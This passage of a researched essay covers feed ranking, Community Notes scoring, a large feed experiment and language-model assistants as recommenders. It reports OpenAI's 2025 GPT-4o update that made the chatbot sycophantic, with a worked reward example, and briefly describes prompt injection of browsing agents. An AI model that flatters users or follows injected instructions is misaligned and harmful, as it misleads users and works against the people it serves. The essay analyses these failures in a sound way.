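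Users can ask in plain language for opposing views as easily as they can ask to avoid them. One participant in the Letterboxd study kept her requests vague on purpose, saying, "I don't want to just be given exactly what I want". She was choosing films, though, and may feel differently about politics. A marketplace of feeds would also let people choose the most partisan one available. With all of these methods, a post's effects on people outside the feed influence its ranking only if users care about those people, or if the company asks a question such as whether the post is good for the world.

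### Why a company might decline a method users like

User satisfaction matters to a company mainly if it brings users back. *Ranking by Engagement* (2023) argues that platforms' leaders care most about long-run retention, usually measured by the number of people who use the service each day. They would give up a lot of engagement for more daily users, and would even accept fewer daily users now if someone could convincingly show that this would lead to more later.

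Long-term effects are difficult to show. Cunningham and colleagues write that tests of a new feature typically run for one or two weeks. When YouTube demoted videos it classified as trashy or tabloid-style, viewing time was down by 0.5% after three weeks, but it had recovered after three months and then kept rising. A two-week test would probably have made the change look like a failure. When Facebook removed some of its quality rules for a random group of users, their activity was higher after a month but lower after two years.

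Changes in satisfaction are also much harder to detect than changes in engagement. Facebook's large ranking change in 2018 raised the share of people reporting the highest level of satisfaction by only 0.5%, and most changes have effects too small to measure reliably. A team that proposes a feed people like slightly more but use slightly less will often have clear evidence that use fell but none that satisfaction rose. A chronological feed can reduce use substantially. Twitter users whom the company kept on a chronological feed for years saw about 38% fewer posts a day than other users, which also gave the company fewer chances to show them ads.

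Survey signals avoided much of this conflict in Meta's test, where satisfaction and engagement rose together. This may be why they are already common on large platforms while the other methods remain rare. Companies therefore have more reason to adopt survey questions whose answers line up with engagement than questions whose answers would lead them to show people less.

Companies should refuse some requests, such as one for dieting videos from someone with an eating disorder, and granting them could also lead to lawsuits. With middleware, an outside firm would choose the posts, but the platform might still get the blame. The platform would also lose control over what appears next to its ads and have to compete with other firms to rank posts, which it now does alone.

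## Ranking for approval across political divides

A feed that follows each user's wishes may leave out political opponents. Bridging-based ranking, by contrast, favours posts that win approval from people who usually disagree. In *Bridging Systems*, Ovadya and Thorburn (2023) say its goal is to increase understanding and trust across divides. They want to make conflict more productive, not to end it or move everyone to the political centre.

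Software can look for bridging posts in people's reactions, their survey answers or the wording of the posts. Ovadya and Thorburn consider one pattern of reactions especially promising, "diverse approval", in which people on different sides of a divide approve of the same post. Majority approval isn't enough, since a large group can outvote a small one without winning over any of its members. People can approve of a post without agreeing with it, as when a conservative finds a liberal's post fair but still rejects its conclusion. Polis, a program used in public consultations in Taiwan, applies the idea by grouping people who vote alike and highlighting statements that win support in every group.

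### How Community Notes chooses notes

The best-known bridging system is X's Community Notes, which began in January 2021 as a Twitter pilot called Birdwatch. Volunteers write short corrections to misleading posts, other volunteers rate the corrections, and an algorithm decides which ones everybody sees. The system doesn't rank the feed. Meta modelled its own programme of user-written notes on X's.

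Twitter at first recommended a note if at least 84% of its ratings were "helpful", a rule that an organised group could exploit. Wojcik, Hilgard and colleagues (2022), in *Birdwatch*, describe the replacement, which they developed at Twitter. It counts "helpful" as 1, "somewhat helpful" as 0.5 and "not helpful" as 0, and predicts each rating as follows:

predicted rating = overall mean + rater's leniency + note's quality + (rater's viewpoint × note's viewpoint).

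Nobody enters a rater's politics into the software. It adjusts all these numbers until its predictions come close to the actual ratings, and it assigns similar viewpoints to people who tend to rate alike. A note's quality is the part of its ratings that the other terms don't explain. X shows a note if its quality is at least 0.40. According to *Algorithmic Intervention Decreases Polarization in Content Moderation* (2026), a note at −0.08 or below is labeled "not helpful", and anything in between is labeled "needs more ratings".

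In an invented example, 80 left-wing raters have a viewpoint of −1 and 20 right-wing raters have a viewpoint of 1. The overall mean is 0.2 and every rater's leniency is 0. All 100 people rate two notes.

| | Note A | Note B |
|---|---|---|
| "Helpful" ratings from the left | 100% | 70% |
| "Helpful" ratings from the right | 0% | 70% |
| "Helpful" ratings overall | 80% | 70% |
| Note's viewpoint | −0.5 | 0 |
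| Note's quality | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| Result | Hidden | Shown |

For Note A, the formula gives 0.2 + 0.3 + (−1 × −0.5) = 1 for left-wing raters and 0.2 + 0.3 + (1 × −0.5) = 0 for right-wing raters. For Note B, it gives 0.2 + 0.5 + 0 = 0.7 for everyone. Note A would win a simple vote, but most of its support comes from its viewpoint, so X would hide it and show Note B.

The real algorithm also penalises large values, five times as heavily for quality as for viewpoint. It therefore attributes a note's ratings to quality only when viewpoint explains them poorly. *Needs More Ratings* (2026) calculates that this penalty has the same effect as giving every note about nine imaginary ratings with no sign of quality. In the example, the penalties would lower Note B's quality to about 0.44 and Note A's to about 0.27. With equal numbers of raters from each side, Note B would have needed about 36 ratings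 to appear, since 0.5 × 36 ÷ (36 + 9) = 0.40.

### Accuracy, speed and hidden notes

Wojcik and colleagues tested the notes by showing Twitter users misleading tweets with or without the notes. In April 2022, people who saw notes that the algorithm had scored highly were 26% less likely to agree with the tweet's main claim. The effect did not differ significantly between Democrats and Republicans. In an earlier round, notes chosen by the new algorithm reduced agreement by 41%, compared with 22% for notes chosen by the old 84% rule. The new algorithm's notes also seemed more helpful to people in both parties, especially to Republicans.

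But when the researchers asked whether the tweet was "accurate", the notes made no significant difference. The researchers suspect that some people accept a correction but still feel that the tweet expresses a larger truth.

Ratings measure whether people find a note helpful, not whether it is true. *Community Notes* (2025), a study of the system across languages, cites research suggesting that published notes tend to be accurate on at least some subjects. In the best-known check, Allen and colleagues judged in 2024 that about 97% of a sample of notes on Covid-19 vaccines were accurate. Vaccines are a favourable subject because raters can link to a large body of medical evidence, which many political claims lack. Bridging also doesn't catch omissions that both sides overlook, so a note can win their approval despite leaving out an important fact.

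In 2025 the Digital Democracy Institute of the Americas, a research group, analysed about 1.7 million notes and found that X had published fewer than one in ten. The average wait for published notes fell from more than 100 days in 2022 to about 14 days in 2025. A few very late notes can raise that average a lot, so a typical published note probably appears much sooner. But people who read a post before its note appears may never see the note. Wojcik and colleagues found that people who saw a note on Twitter were less likely to share the post, so a delay allows more sharing.

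Some of this withholding is deliberate. Wojcik and colleagues preferred hiding good notes to publishing bad ones, and X now holds back some promising notes to collect more ratings. Many hidden notes may deserve to stay hidden, but the algorithm can't distinguish a biased note from an accurate one that embarrasses one side. If Note A had correctly said that a right-wing candidate invented a statistic, and right-wing raters had rejected it out of loyalty, its score would have been the same. Community Notes is therefore least useful when the two sides disagree about the facts.

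### Five new feeds on three platforms

Community Notes adds corrections to posts without reordering them, so its record can't show whether a bridging feed would make people less hostile. In *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026) tested five alternative feeds during and after the 2024 US presidential election. Three came from a competition judged by academics, and the other two used software from Jigsaw, a Google unit that helped fund the experiment.

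Participants installed a Chrome extension that altered their Facebook, Reddit and X feeds on desktop computers. Each time someone opened a feed, the extension sent up to about 50 posts to the researchers' server, which could reorder, remove or add posts. The comparison group's posts went through the same server unchanged, so both groups had the same delay.

| Method | Change to the feed |
|---|---|
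| Promote civil posts | Moved up posts and comments showing qualities such as reasoning, compassion, respect and curiosity |
| Promote civil posts and demote hostile ones | Also moved down insults, threats, fearmongering and moral outrage |
| Challenge stereotypes | Replaced the most political fifth of posts with surprising ones, such as a Democrat rejecting a typically liberal policy |
| Diverse approval | Replaced political posts with ones that a language model expected both Democrats and Republicans to value |
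| Add news | Added posts from 95 reliable news outlets, up to 15% of the feed |

The experiment ran from September 2024 to February 2025, and the main analysis covers 9,386 people. The table shows the effects on affective polarisation and an index of users' experiences, both in standard deviations, and on daily minutes of use. "n.s." means not significant at the 5% level.

| Method | Affective polarisation | Reported experience | Facebook | Reddit | X |
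|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Promote civil posts | −0.015 (n.s.) | −0.025 (n.s.) | −0.30 (n.s.) | −0.19 (n.s.) | +0.15 (n.s.) |
| Promote civil posts and demote hostile ones | −0.042 | −0.016 (n.s.) | −0.37 | −0.22 | +0.48 |
| Challenge stereotypes | −0.020 (n.s.) | −0.064 | −0.46 | −0.14 (n.s.) | +0.36 |
| Diverse approval | −0.011 (n.s.) | −0.010 (n.s.) | +0.06 (n.s.) | +0.01 (n.s.) | −0.51 |
| Add news | −0.044 | −0.068 | −0.38 | −0.04 (n.s.) | +0.19 (n.s.) |
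| All five together | −0.027 | −0.038 | −0.37 | −0.20 | +0.32 |

Diverse approval, the method closest to Community Notes, had the smallest estimated effect on polarisation. The experiment therefore supports demoting hostile posts and adding news more strongly than it supports ranking by approval across divides. It doesn't refute that kind of ranking, because the method used a language model to predict what each party would value instead of using approval from real people, and the researchers did not systematically check the predictions.

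Promoting civil posts without demoting hostile ones had no significant effect either. *Upranking Civility*, an entry in the Prosocial Design Network's library of evidence on platform design, lists a single null result as the evidence for this method. The combined method may have worked because it also demoted hostile posts, although its effect on polarisation was not statistically distinguishable from that of promotion alone.

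Adding news did not improve people's scores on a quiz about recent events. The five methods together did not significantly change wellbeing, empathy for the other party or support for partisan violence, but participants became slightly more trusting of people in general.

### How solid is the fall in polarisation?

The combined fall of 0.027 standard deviations is tiny. On a bell curve, it would move a person from the 50th percentile to about the 49th. The gap between people's ratings of the two parties averaged about 40 degrees and fell by 1.5. Stray and colleagues compare this to reversing two and a half years of rising American polarisation, which is fair if the change lasts.

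The fall in polarisation is also uncertain. The 95% confidence interval for the change in degrees runs from a fall of about 3 to a very slight rise, so the 1.5-degree fall isn't significant at the 5% level. The fall of 0.027 is significant because it is measured on a broader index, which also covers how comfortable people are having friends from each party. Its p-value is about 0.02, meaning that chance alone would produce a change at least that large about one time in 50. But Stray and colleagues registered ten main outcomes in advance, and a strict correction for ten tests requires a p-value below 0.005. The worsening of users' experience meets that threshold, but the fall in polarisation doesn't.

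All five estimates pointed towards less polarisation, which is encouraging, but they aren't independent because the methods shared one comparison group. If that group became slightly more polarised by chance, all five methods would look effective.

Stray and colleagues liken their 1.5-degree result to the 2.1-degree change that Piccardi and colleagues found on X. But the X result measures warmth towards the other party, whereas the 1.5 degrees also include feelings about one's own party. In the Challenge, people became slightly warmer towards their opponents and slightly cooler towards their own side, by similar amounts, and neither change was statistically significant on its own. A voter who came to dislike both parties more equally would also count as less polarised on this measure, which few people would regard as mutual understanding.

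Many participants dropped out. The researchers screened more than 250,000 people, and 17,095 installed the extension. Only 5,700 completed the survey before the election and 3,739 the one in January, far below the roughly 12,000 the researchers had hoped for. People in the treated groups completed follow-up surveys at almost the same rate as the comparison group, so there is little sign that the new feeds drove people away. But the kinds of people who stayed may still have differed between groups. For example, a feed that annoyed partisans might lose them while keeping moderates who would otherwise have left.

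About 62% of participants were Democrats or leaned that way. Polarisation fell by similar amounts among Democrats and everyone else, so this imbalance matters less for the main result than for users' experience. That experience worsened mainly for Democrats, so a more balanced sample might have produced a smaller decline.

The restriction to desktop computers probably made the effects smaller, since participants' phones still showed the usual feeds. Everyone recruited said that at least 30% of their social media use was on a desktop, which also makes them unusual. The effect may also depend on X. Among people who hadn't used X before the experiment, the fall in polarisation was only 0.015 standard deviations and not significant, though this estimate may simply be less precise because the group was smaller. Leaving out only those who had used X for more than five minutes a week still gave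 a fall of 0.027, so heavy X users don't explain the overall result.

The attitude results also cover only three to four months of using the new feeds, though that is much longer than the week that Piccardi and colleagues tested. Two methods started in early September and the rest in October, and the last survey was in January. The Prosocial Ranking Challenge's *It's Possible to Reduce Polarization without Reducing Engagement* therefore goes too far in calling the effects of an algorithmic change permanent. A platform could keep a new ranking running indefinitely, but nobody has measured whether its effect would grow, hold steady or fade over several years.

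The researchers expect larger effects if a platform adopts such a ranking for everyone, because it would also cover phones, less polarised users might share less polarising posts, and politicians and journalists would have a reason to write differently. Facebook's 2018 ranking change gives this some support, because political parties said they had adapted to it. But the experiment couldn't test any of these effects, and writers may learn to imitate civility without becoming fairer.

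### "Without sacrificing engagement"

The paper's subtitle refers to reducing polarisation "without sacrificing engagement", but Stafford points out in *Another algorithm is possible* that use fell on two of the three platforms. The 0.37-minute fall on Facebook was about 6.5% of participants' browser time there, not far below the 9% fall when Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues hid toxic posts. Use fell by about 11% on Reddit and rose by about 11% on X. These percentages look large next to the minutes because participants used each site so little on their computers.

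A separate estimate for all three platforms together is a loss of 0.19 minutes a day, or about 2%, which isn't statistically significant. That may reassure someone who cares about social media as a whole, but not the individual companies, since Meta, for example, earns nothing from extra time on X. Some of the lost time may also have moved to phones, where the extension couldn't measure it.

The combined figures for all five methods may mostly reflect the two civility methods. For time spent, and for actions such as likes and shares, they are almost identical to the combined figures for those two alone. The other three methods began a month later, and the statistical model compares people partly by start date, which may have given those three almost no weight. The combined figure for time spent on X is a rise of 0.32 minutes, but a simple average of the five results is a rise of 0.13 minutes,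 and diverse approval reduced time on X by half a minute.

The claim therefore holds best for X, and only for some methods there. Stafford speculates that X had promoted so much infuriating material that participants found the new feeds a relief and stayed longer. If so, a company that has promoted too much hostility could gain by demoting it. The researchers say they don't know why the platforms differed.

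Reported experience got slightly worse, mainly because of the methods that challenged stereotypes and added news. The survey asked whether people had learned something useful, made a meaningful connection, or seen something that upset them or seemed bad for the world. News can be depressing, and both methods brought in posts from accounts people had not chosen to follow. Promoting civil posts and demoting hostile ones reduced polarisation without a significant loss in reported experience, which makes it the most promising of the five methods, even though it reduced the time people spent on Facebook.

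The Bluesky experiment with 2,000 users tested a feed that played down extreme accounts without evaluating the content of their posts. People enjoyed it more than an engagement-based feed, according to Kellogg Insight's *Can We Take the Doom Out of Scrolling?* (2026). The engagement-based feed also led people to overestimate how much others in their network disliked the other party.

### Who decides that a calmer feed is better?

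Ovadya and Thorburn acknowledge that conflict can drive social change and that many people see no duty to build trust with groups that reject human rights. They also cite a study in which an intervention reduced hostility between parties but increased support for partisan violence. A polarisation score can't determine which of these effects matters more, so someone has to decide.

Supporters of bridging reply that every feed directs attention somehow, and that companies adopted engagement ranking with much less scrutiny than critics now apply to bridging. This is a good answer to anyone who thinks the existing feed is neutral, but it doesn't establish that a company or a group of researchers has the authority to choose a political goal for millions of people.

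Few users would ever read the details that contain this choice. In the Challenge's combined method, a post lost points for moral outrage, defined in the software as anger or disgust at people who seem to violate the author's values. A woman's post describing how the police beat her son could lose points for this. It would also gain points for telling a personal story, which had three times the weight, so it might still rise in the ranking. A post by a stranger who was just as angry about the beating but had no personal story to tell would be more likely to fall.

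Such a feed can be optional rather than imposed. Jonathan Stray, who led the Challenge, and the researcher Renée DiResta have since introduced MySky, an adjustable Bluesky feed that favours constructive posts, including angry ones. More than 60,000 people were using it by the end of August 2026, according to *Now You Can Choose a Constructive Feed* (Tech and Social Cohesion, 2026). But the people who seek out a constructive feed may be the ones who need it least, so a voluntary feed will probably do less for society than a new default would.

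### Minorities on and off the main divide

Bridging can protect a minority better than voting does, because a large group can't win by numbers alone. In the invented example, 20 right-wing raters stopped a note that 80 left-wing raters supported and that would have passed under a simple majority. The same power lets a minority block a true note.

This protection depends on the software representing the minority's viewpoint as a separate one. X gives each rater a single number, which usually works like a position on a line. *Two Fault Lines* (2026) reports that X uses only one number to avoid fitting the model to chance patterns, and that it expects to add more as its data grow. In the original data, adding a second number barely improved the predictions. That is a sensible reason to keep the model simple, but a model can describe a small group badly with little effect on its average accuracy.

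Suppose a post spreads a false rumour about a small religious community. If raters on the left and right share the prejudice behind the rumour, both may reject a note correcting it, and the algorithm will treat their agreement as evidence that the note is poor. Ovadya and Thorburn accept that left and right can unite around prejudice against a disadvantaged group, and suggest that bridging may need extra limits. Rules against hate speech could be one such limit, though they wouldn't help with rumours that don't break them.

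### Gaming the ratings

Hostile groups could use fake accounts to push notes through or keep them hidden. Twitter required people joining the pilot to have a verified phone number and no recent violations of its rules. The algorithm also ran twice. After the first run, it dropped people whose early ratings matched fewer than two thirds of the provisional results and people who had written too many poor notes, then recalculated the scores. The filtering removed roughly half of the raters and ratings.

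*Gaming Consensus* (2026), a study of coordinated manipulation, lists newer safeguards at X, such as software that looks for groups of accounts that rate together. X also publishes the algorithm and its data, so outsiders can reproduce its decisions and look for signs of abuse. Manipulators can study the same files, but secrecy would make it harder for others to notice successful manipulation.

Safeguards can also silence honest raters. *Auditing the Auditors* (2026) points out that supporting a note the algorithm later judges unhelpful can count against a rater. A volunteer who wants to keep their influence may therefore rate notes the way they expect others to. Someone with sincere but unusual opinions can also look like a troublemaker. If many raters guess at the consensus instead of giving their own opinion, their agreement is weaker evidence.

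People could game a bridging feed without fake accounts. Nearly everyone likes a funny cat video, so a feed that rewarded diverse approval for all posts might fill up with such videos and do nothing about political divides. The Challenge's diverse approval method avoided this by accepting only posts about political or social issues as replacements. Politicians could still learn to post empty statements that offend nobody, and Ovadya and Thorburn list such "bridging-bait" among the unsolved problems.

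## Language models as recommenders

People now get many recommendations by asking a chatbot instead of scrolling through a feed. A chatbot such as ChatGPT can suggest a laptop, summarise the news or advise someone whether to leave a job. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Ads expands to 26 new countries*, more than 1.2 billion people were using ChatGPT each week by October 2026. A feed ranks posts that other people wrote, and users can scroll past the ones they dislike. A chatbot writes the recommendation itself and may name only two or three options, so the user sees less of what it left out.

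Some assistants are also agents, meaning they can carry out tasks, such as browsing websites, with little supervision. An agent could read several feeds for its user and decide what is worth showing.

### Agents that choose for the user

Lazar, Thorburn and colleagues (2024) argue in *Large Language Models, and LLM-Based Agents* that agents built on language models could free people from engagement ranking. They object that today's recommenders depend on constant tracking, concentrate power in the companies with the most data, treat behaviour as if it were considered preference, and give users little control.

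All four problems come largely from the need for behavioural data. A conventional recommender learns what a post is about mainly from who clicked on it, while a language model can read the post. The agent that Lazar and colleagues describe would have four parts:

- a written description of what the user wants, which the user can read and correct
- a record of what the user has seen lately
- a way of finding items, on one platform or across the web
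- a language model that compares the items with the description and ranks them

A scientist who visits X only to find new papers could have an agent collect them from research archives, blogs and forums instead. The agent could also combine friends' posts from Bluesky, Threads, LinkedIn and Mastodon. It would replace a company's ranking, whereas CTRL-Rec adds a user's written requests to that ranking.

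The agent might recommend less accurately than current recommenders. Lazar and colleagues cite research in which recommenders based on written profiles did only about as well as matrix factorisation, a method Netflix used ten years ago. They also expect fears of filter bubbles to prove exaggerated, because users can ask for variety. But in Milli and colleagues' audit, people asked for less content from their political opponents.

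Security is a bigger problem. In a "prompt injection" attack, someone hides instructions in a web page and the agent follows them. Lazar and colleagues call this threat serious but not clearly worse than the present situation. That is hard to accept when the agent can send messages or spend money, since a feed can only show its user misleading content.

Platforms also have good reason to keep agents out, because agents don't look at ads. Lazar (2024) expects in *Frontier AI Ethics* that the major platforms will restrict such agents, and sees more promise in social networks built on open protocols. If agents replaced most human visits, someone would still have to pay to host and moderate the posts the agents read.

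### Who owns the agent and who pays for it

The case for agents depends on who controls them. Lazar and colleagues write that if only today's dominant platforms build language-model recommenders, the old incentives will probably shape the new systems too. They hope that independent developers will compete, because some companies publish capable models for anyone to use and computing costs are falling. In a 2025 revision of their paper, they thought that within two years personal devices might be able to run the best models then available.

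Cheaper computing would make agents less expensive to run, but it wouldn't settle who pays for them. As with feeds, a company that charges a flat fee mainly wants renewals, one that sells advertising wants attention, and a shop that gives its agent away can steer people towards its own products. The written profile adds to the danger, because a company that knows a user's hopes and weaknesses can exploit that user more precisely than one that knows only their clicks. Lazar and colleagues concede that agents could give technology companies finer control over people's lives.

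Few people change the settings on their feeds, and probably few would look for an independent agent. Most would use whichever one came with their phone or existing assistant.

### How approval became flattery

An assistant can learn to please users in ways that harm them, even if it carries no ads. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, that made it noticeably more sycophantic, meaning it agreed with users and praised them without good reason. OpenAI admitted in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that the model also validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged people to act on impulse.

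OpenAI trains its models partly by reinforcement learning. The model writes responses, software scores them using several reward signals, and training makes high-scoring responses more likely. The relative weights of these signals affect which responses the model learns to give, just as scoring weights affect what a feed shows. The April update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of answers.

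In an invented example, a user asks about a poor business plan, and

score = quality + thumbs-up weight × chance of a thumbs-up.

| | Frank answer | Flattering answer |
|---|---|---|
| Quality | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| Chance of a thumbs-up | 0.3 | 0.7 |
| Score with a thumbs-up weight of 0.25 | 0.875 | 0.775 |
| Score with a thumbs-up weight of 1 | 1.1 | 1.3 |

Training favours flattery when the weight is above 0.5. Bad weights make a language model write the wrong answers, whereas in a feed they promote the wrong existing posts.

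OpenAI's checks before the release didn't stop the sycophantic model. The model did well in automated tests, and the small group of users who tried it in an A/B test seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy and went ahead because of the positive signals from users. It completed the release on Friday 25 April. By Sunday the problem was clear, and that night staff changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage. On Monday they began restoring the earlier version, which took about a day.

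OpenAI's early assessment is that the update's changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that the ratings probably made the shift larger. The update also changed how the model used its memory of past conversations, and the ratings' contribution has not been proven. In its first statement, which Willison (2025) quotes, OpenAI said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

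The case also suggests that asking users what they think may not fix feeds. A thumbs-up is a deliberate judgement, closer to a survey answer than to a click. But someone who rates advice immediately can't yet know whether it will work, and in the two-selves model, praise may appeal to the impulsive self even when the reflective self would prefer criticism.

Later research suggests that the problem extends beyond one update. Anderson, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, summarise studies in which models endorsed questionable accounts of events far more often than people did. In other studies, users readily took personal advice from assistants without any gain in wellbeing, and sycophantic models made people more dependent and less inclined to help others. People who consulted such models about a conflict also felt less responsible for it and were less willing to repair the relationship.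 The effect on the other person in the conflict is an externality, because that person took no part in the conversation with the model.

Anderson and colleagues want companies to offer an optional mode trained and tested for long-term wellbeing, using measures such as later regret and progress towards goals. Users could choose whether the assistant does as they ask, thinks a problem through with them or challenges them, and could always overrule it. This avoids imposing one idea of a good life on everyone, but people have to switch the mode on, and those who most enjoy flattery may be the least likely to do so. Users have complained that assistants were too affirming, and then complained when the assistants became colder.

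### Advertising beside the answer

OpenAI began testing ads in ChatGPT in the United States on 9 February 2026. OpenAI's *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026) commits the company to several rules:

- Ads don't influence answers, and they carry a label and appear separately.
- Advertisers receive totals of views and clicks, but no chats or personal details.
- Only adults on the Free and Go plans see ads.
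- Ads don't appear near sensitive topics such as health, mental health or politics.

OpenAI's software picks ads in ChatGPT using the current conversation and, if the user allows it, past chats. *Ads in ChatGPT*, OpenAI's help page for advertisers, describes a "relevance-weighted, second-price auction" and suggests starting with a maximum bid of $3 to $5 per click. OpenAI doesn't give the formula, but in the usual form of such an auction, the software multiplies each bid by a relevance score, and the winner pays just enough to beat the runner-up. For example, if a meal-kit company bids $4 with a relevance of 0.5 and a grocer bids $3 with a relevance of 0.8, the grocer wins by 2.4 to 2.0 and pays 2.0 ÷ 0.8, or $2.50, per click.

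OpenAI uses a separate system to choose ChatGPT's ads, so a fault in it doesn't delay the chatbot's reply, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Keeps ChatGPT Ads Outside Its Answer Generation System* (2026). The separation makes it less likely that an advertiser can buy a favourable answer. But OpenAI still has an interest in longer conversations, which leave room for more ads, and in answers that make people want to buy something. If it chose between two versions of a model by how often users came back, advertising could influence the answers even if no advertiser had any control over them. There is no public evidence that this has happened.

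OpenAI lets free users opt out of ads in exchange for fewer daily messages, so outsiders could test for direct steering by asking the same shopping questions from free accounts with and without ads. This test couldn't detect a bias in the underlying model, because both groups of accounts would be using the same model.

OpenAI's financial stake in advertising is still small. Its *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026) reports that by the end of August the ads were earning at a rate of $1 billion a year from more than a billion weekly users, or about a dollar per user per year. Meta earned roughly $17 in advertising per daily user in one quarter. OpenAI also sells subscriptions and business services, so it depends on ads much less than Meta does. But The Information's *OpenAI Expands ChatGPT Ads to 26 More Countries* reports that the number of advertisers rose from 20,000 in late August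 to more than 100,000 in October.

In September, OpenAI began testing Sponsored Agents, a new ad format described in its *Reimagining advertising with AI*. Someone who clicks an ad can start a conversation with an agent that a business pays for. Because this conversation is itself an advertisement, the rule that ads don't influence ChatGPT's answers offers little protection here.

Zoë Hitzig, a researcher at OpenAI, resigned when the ads began. SiliconANGLE (2026) reports that she has "deep reservations" about the company's strategy and compares it to Facebook's mistakes, though she doesn't object to advertising as such. She says people have confided in ChatGPT to an unprecedented degree. In her essay *OpenAI is making the mistakes Facebook made. I quit*, reprinted by DT Next, she writes that OpenAI seemed to have stopped asking the questions she had joined to help answer.

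Google and Microsoft show ads in their AI search and assistant products, while the AI search company Perplexity has abandoned ads, according to *LLM Ads Explained* (2026).

### Recommenders as a test of AI alignment

In *Aligning Recommender Systems as Cause Area*, written before ChatGPT existed, Vendrov and Nixon argued that work on recommenders would help with the larger problem of aligning artificial general intelligence, or AI that can do most of what people can. Both kinds of system have to learn what people value from imperfect feedback, explain their choices and resist manipulation. Recommenders already had billions of users and determined attackers, so researchers could quickly test whether an idea worked. They also imagined a recommender that would let people describe goals such as getting fit.

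Vendrov and a co-author estimated that people spent 2.4 billion hours a day on Facebook, YouTube and Netflix, or 100 million years of human time every year. If better recommendations improved that time by 1%, the gain would equal a million years of healthy life annually. Vendrov had very low confidence in these numbers, and according to a note added in 2021, the evidence of harm from recommenders was weak.

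The GPT-4o case supports their view that the two problems overlap. Facebook and YouTube had already found short tests giving the opposite result from long ones, yet a short test still misled OpenAI. There is less support for Vendrov and Nixon's expectation that companies would adopt aligned recommenders once these proved practical and profitable. Meta did adopt survey predictions that raised both satisfaction and engagement, but hiding toxic posts reduced Facebook's ad views, and a company has little reason to adopt a change like that.

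They also saw risks if such recommenders work well. Software that can reduce anger can also increase it, and people who come to trust a well-behaved recommender may trust more powerful AI too readily.

### Longer horizons and better institutions

Researchers at Google have since returned to the comparison in *Alignment Myopia in Generative AI* (Denton, Davani and colleagues, 2026). They use "alignment myopia" to mean training models on what people like in the moment and neglecting what happens to them later. They cite a year-long study of cancer specialists who became more productive early on but gradually lost expertise. Ratings collected after each answer would have reflected only the productivity gains.

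Recommender companies noticed that clicks were a poor guide to users' interests and switched to "long-term value", but they mostly measured it by retention. Retention is also a poor guide, because people may keep returning out of habit or because their friends are there. An AI company that trained its assistant to maximise subscription renewals would make the same mistake.

Denton and colleagues want companies to measure how their models affect users' skills, relationships, emotions and independence. Such studies are slow, and it is hard to trace a change in someone's life to a model's behaviour. OpenAI made five major updates to GPT-4o in its first year, so a year-long study of its users would have combined the effects of several versions. The evidence of harm is also mixed. AI companions can reduce loneliness in people who already have some social contact.

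Better measurement won't help if a company has no reason to act on it. Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2025), in *Full-Stack Alignment*, therefore propose aligning institutions along with AI systems. They describe how a user's wish for meaningful connection becomes an engagement figure in the recommender, then daily active users in the company's reports, then quarterly revenue in the market. What the user wanted can get lost even if each level does its job perfectly.

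One proposed remedy is a "thick" model of value, which records why people want something as well as what they choose. A list of preferences can show that someone spends hours scrolling, but not whether they do it to keep up with friends or out of compulsion. Principles written in plain text carry more meaning but can be interpreted in conflicting ways. With a thick model, an assistant asked about health might find out that the user wants energy to enjoy life rather than the longest possible life.

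This proposal extends Hou and Green's levels by explaining how information gets lost between them. Even a company that understood a user's values perfectly could earn more by ignoring them, so the proposal also needs changes in law, ownership or payment. Someone must also decide which wishes count as values and which as compulsions. Edelman and colleagues acknowledge that the approach is mostly theoretical so far. They also present political polarisation as a result of engagement ranking with more confidence than the experiments on feeds support.

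### Where the comparison fails

An assistant can ask users what they want, while a feed mostly has to guess. In *Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models* (2023), a language model reads what someone has said about their tastes and estimates the probability that they would want to read a given article. A few questions could replace weeks of tracking, and the assistant could ask a month later whether its advice had helped. But answering questions takes effort, and a company that judges its assistant by how smoothly conversations go may train it not to ask them.

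Assistants also have no shared public feed. Nobody can go viral in a private chat or collect angry replies from strangers, so the experiments on hostile posts are weak evidence of how chatbots affect politics. But privacy also makes faults harder to see, because other people can't add a note to a misleading answer they haven't read, as they can to a misleading post on X. Researchers using synthetic accounts also have trouble finding these faults, because an answer may depend on everything a real user has said before.

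The users of an assistant do share the same model. OpenAI's April 2025 update, which made ChatGPT more flattering, reached its users within two days without any author having to write flattering posts. A political slant could spread the same way. Williams-Ceci and colleagues, cited by Denton and colleagues, found in 2026 that biased AI writing assistants shifted people's attitudes on social issues.
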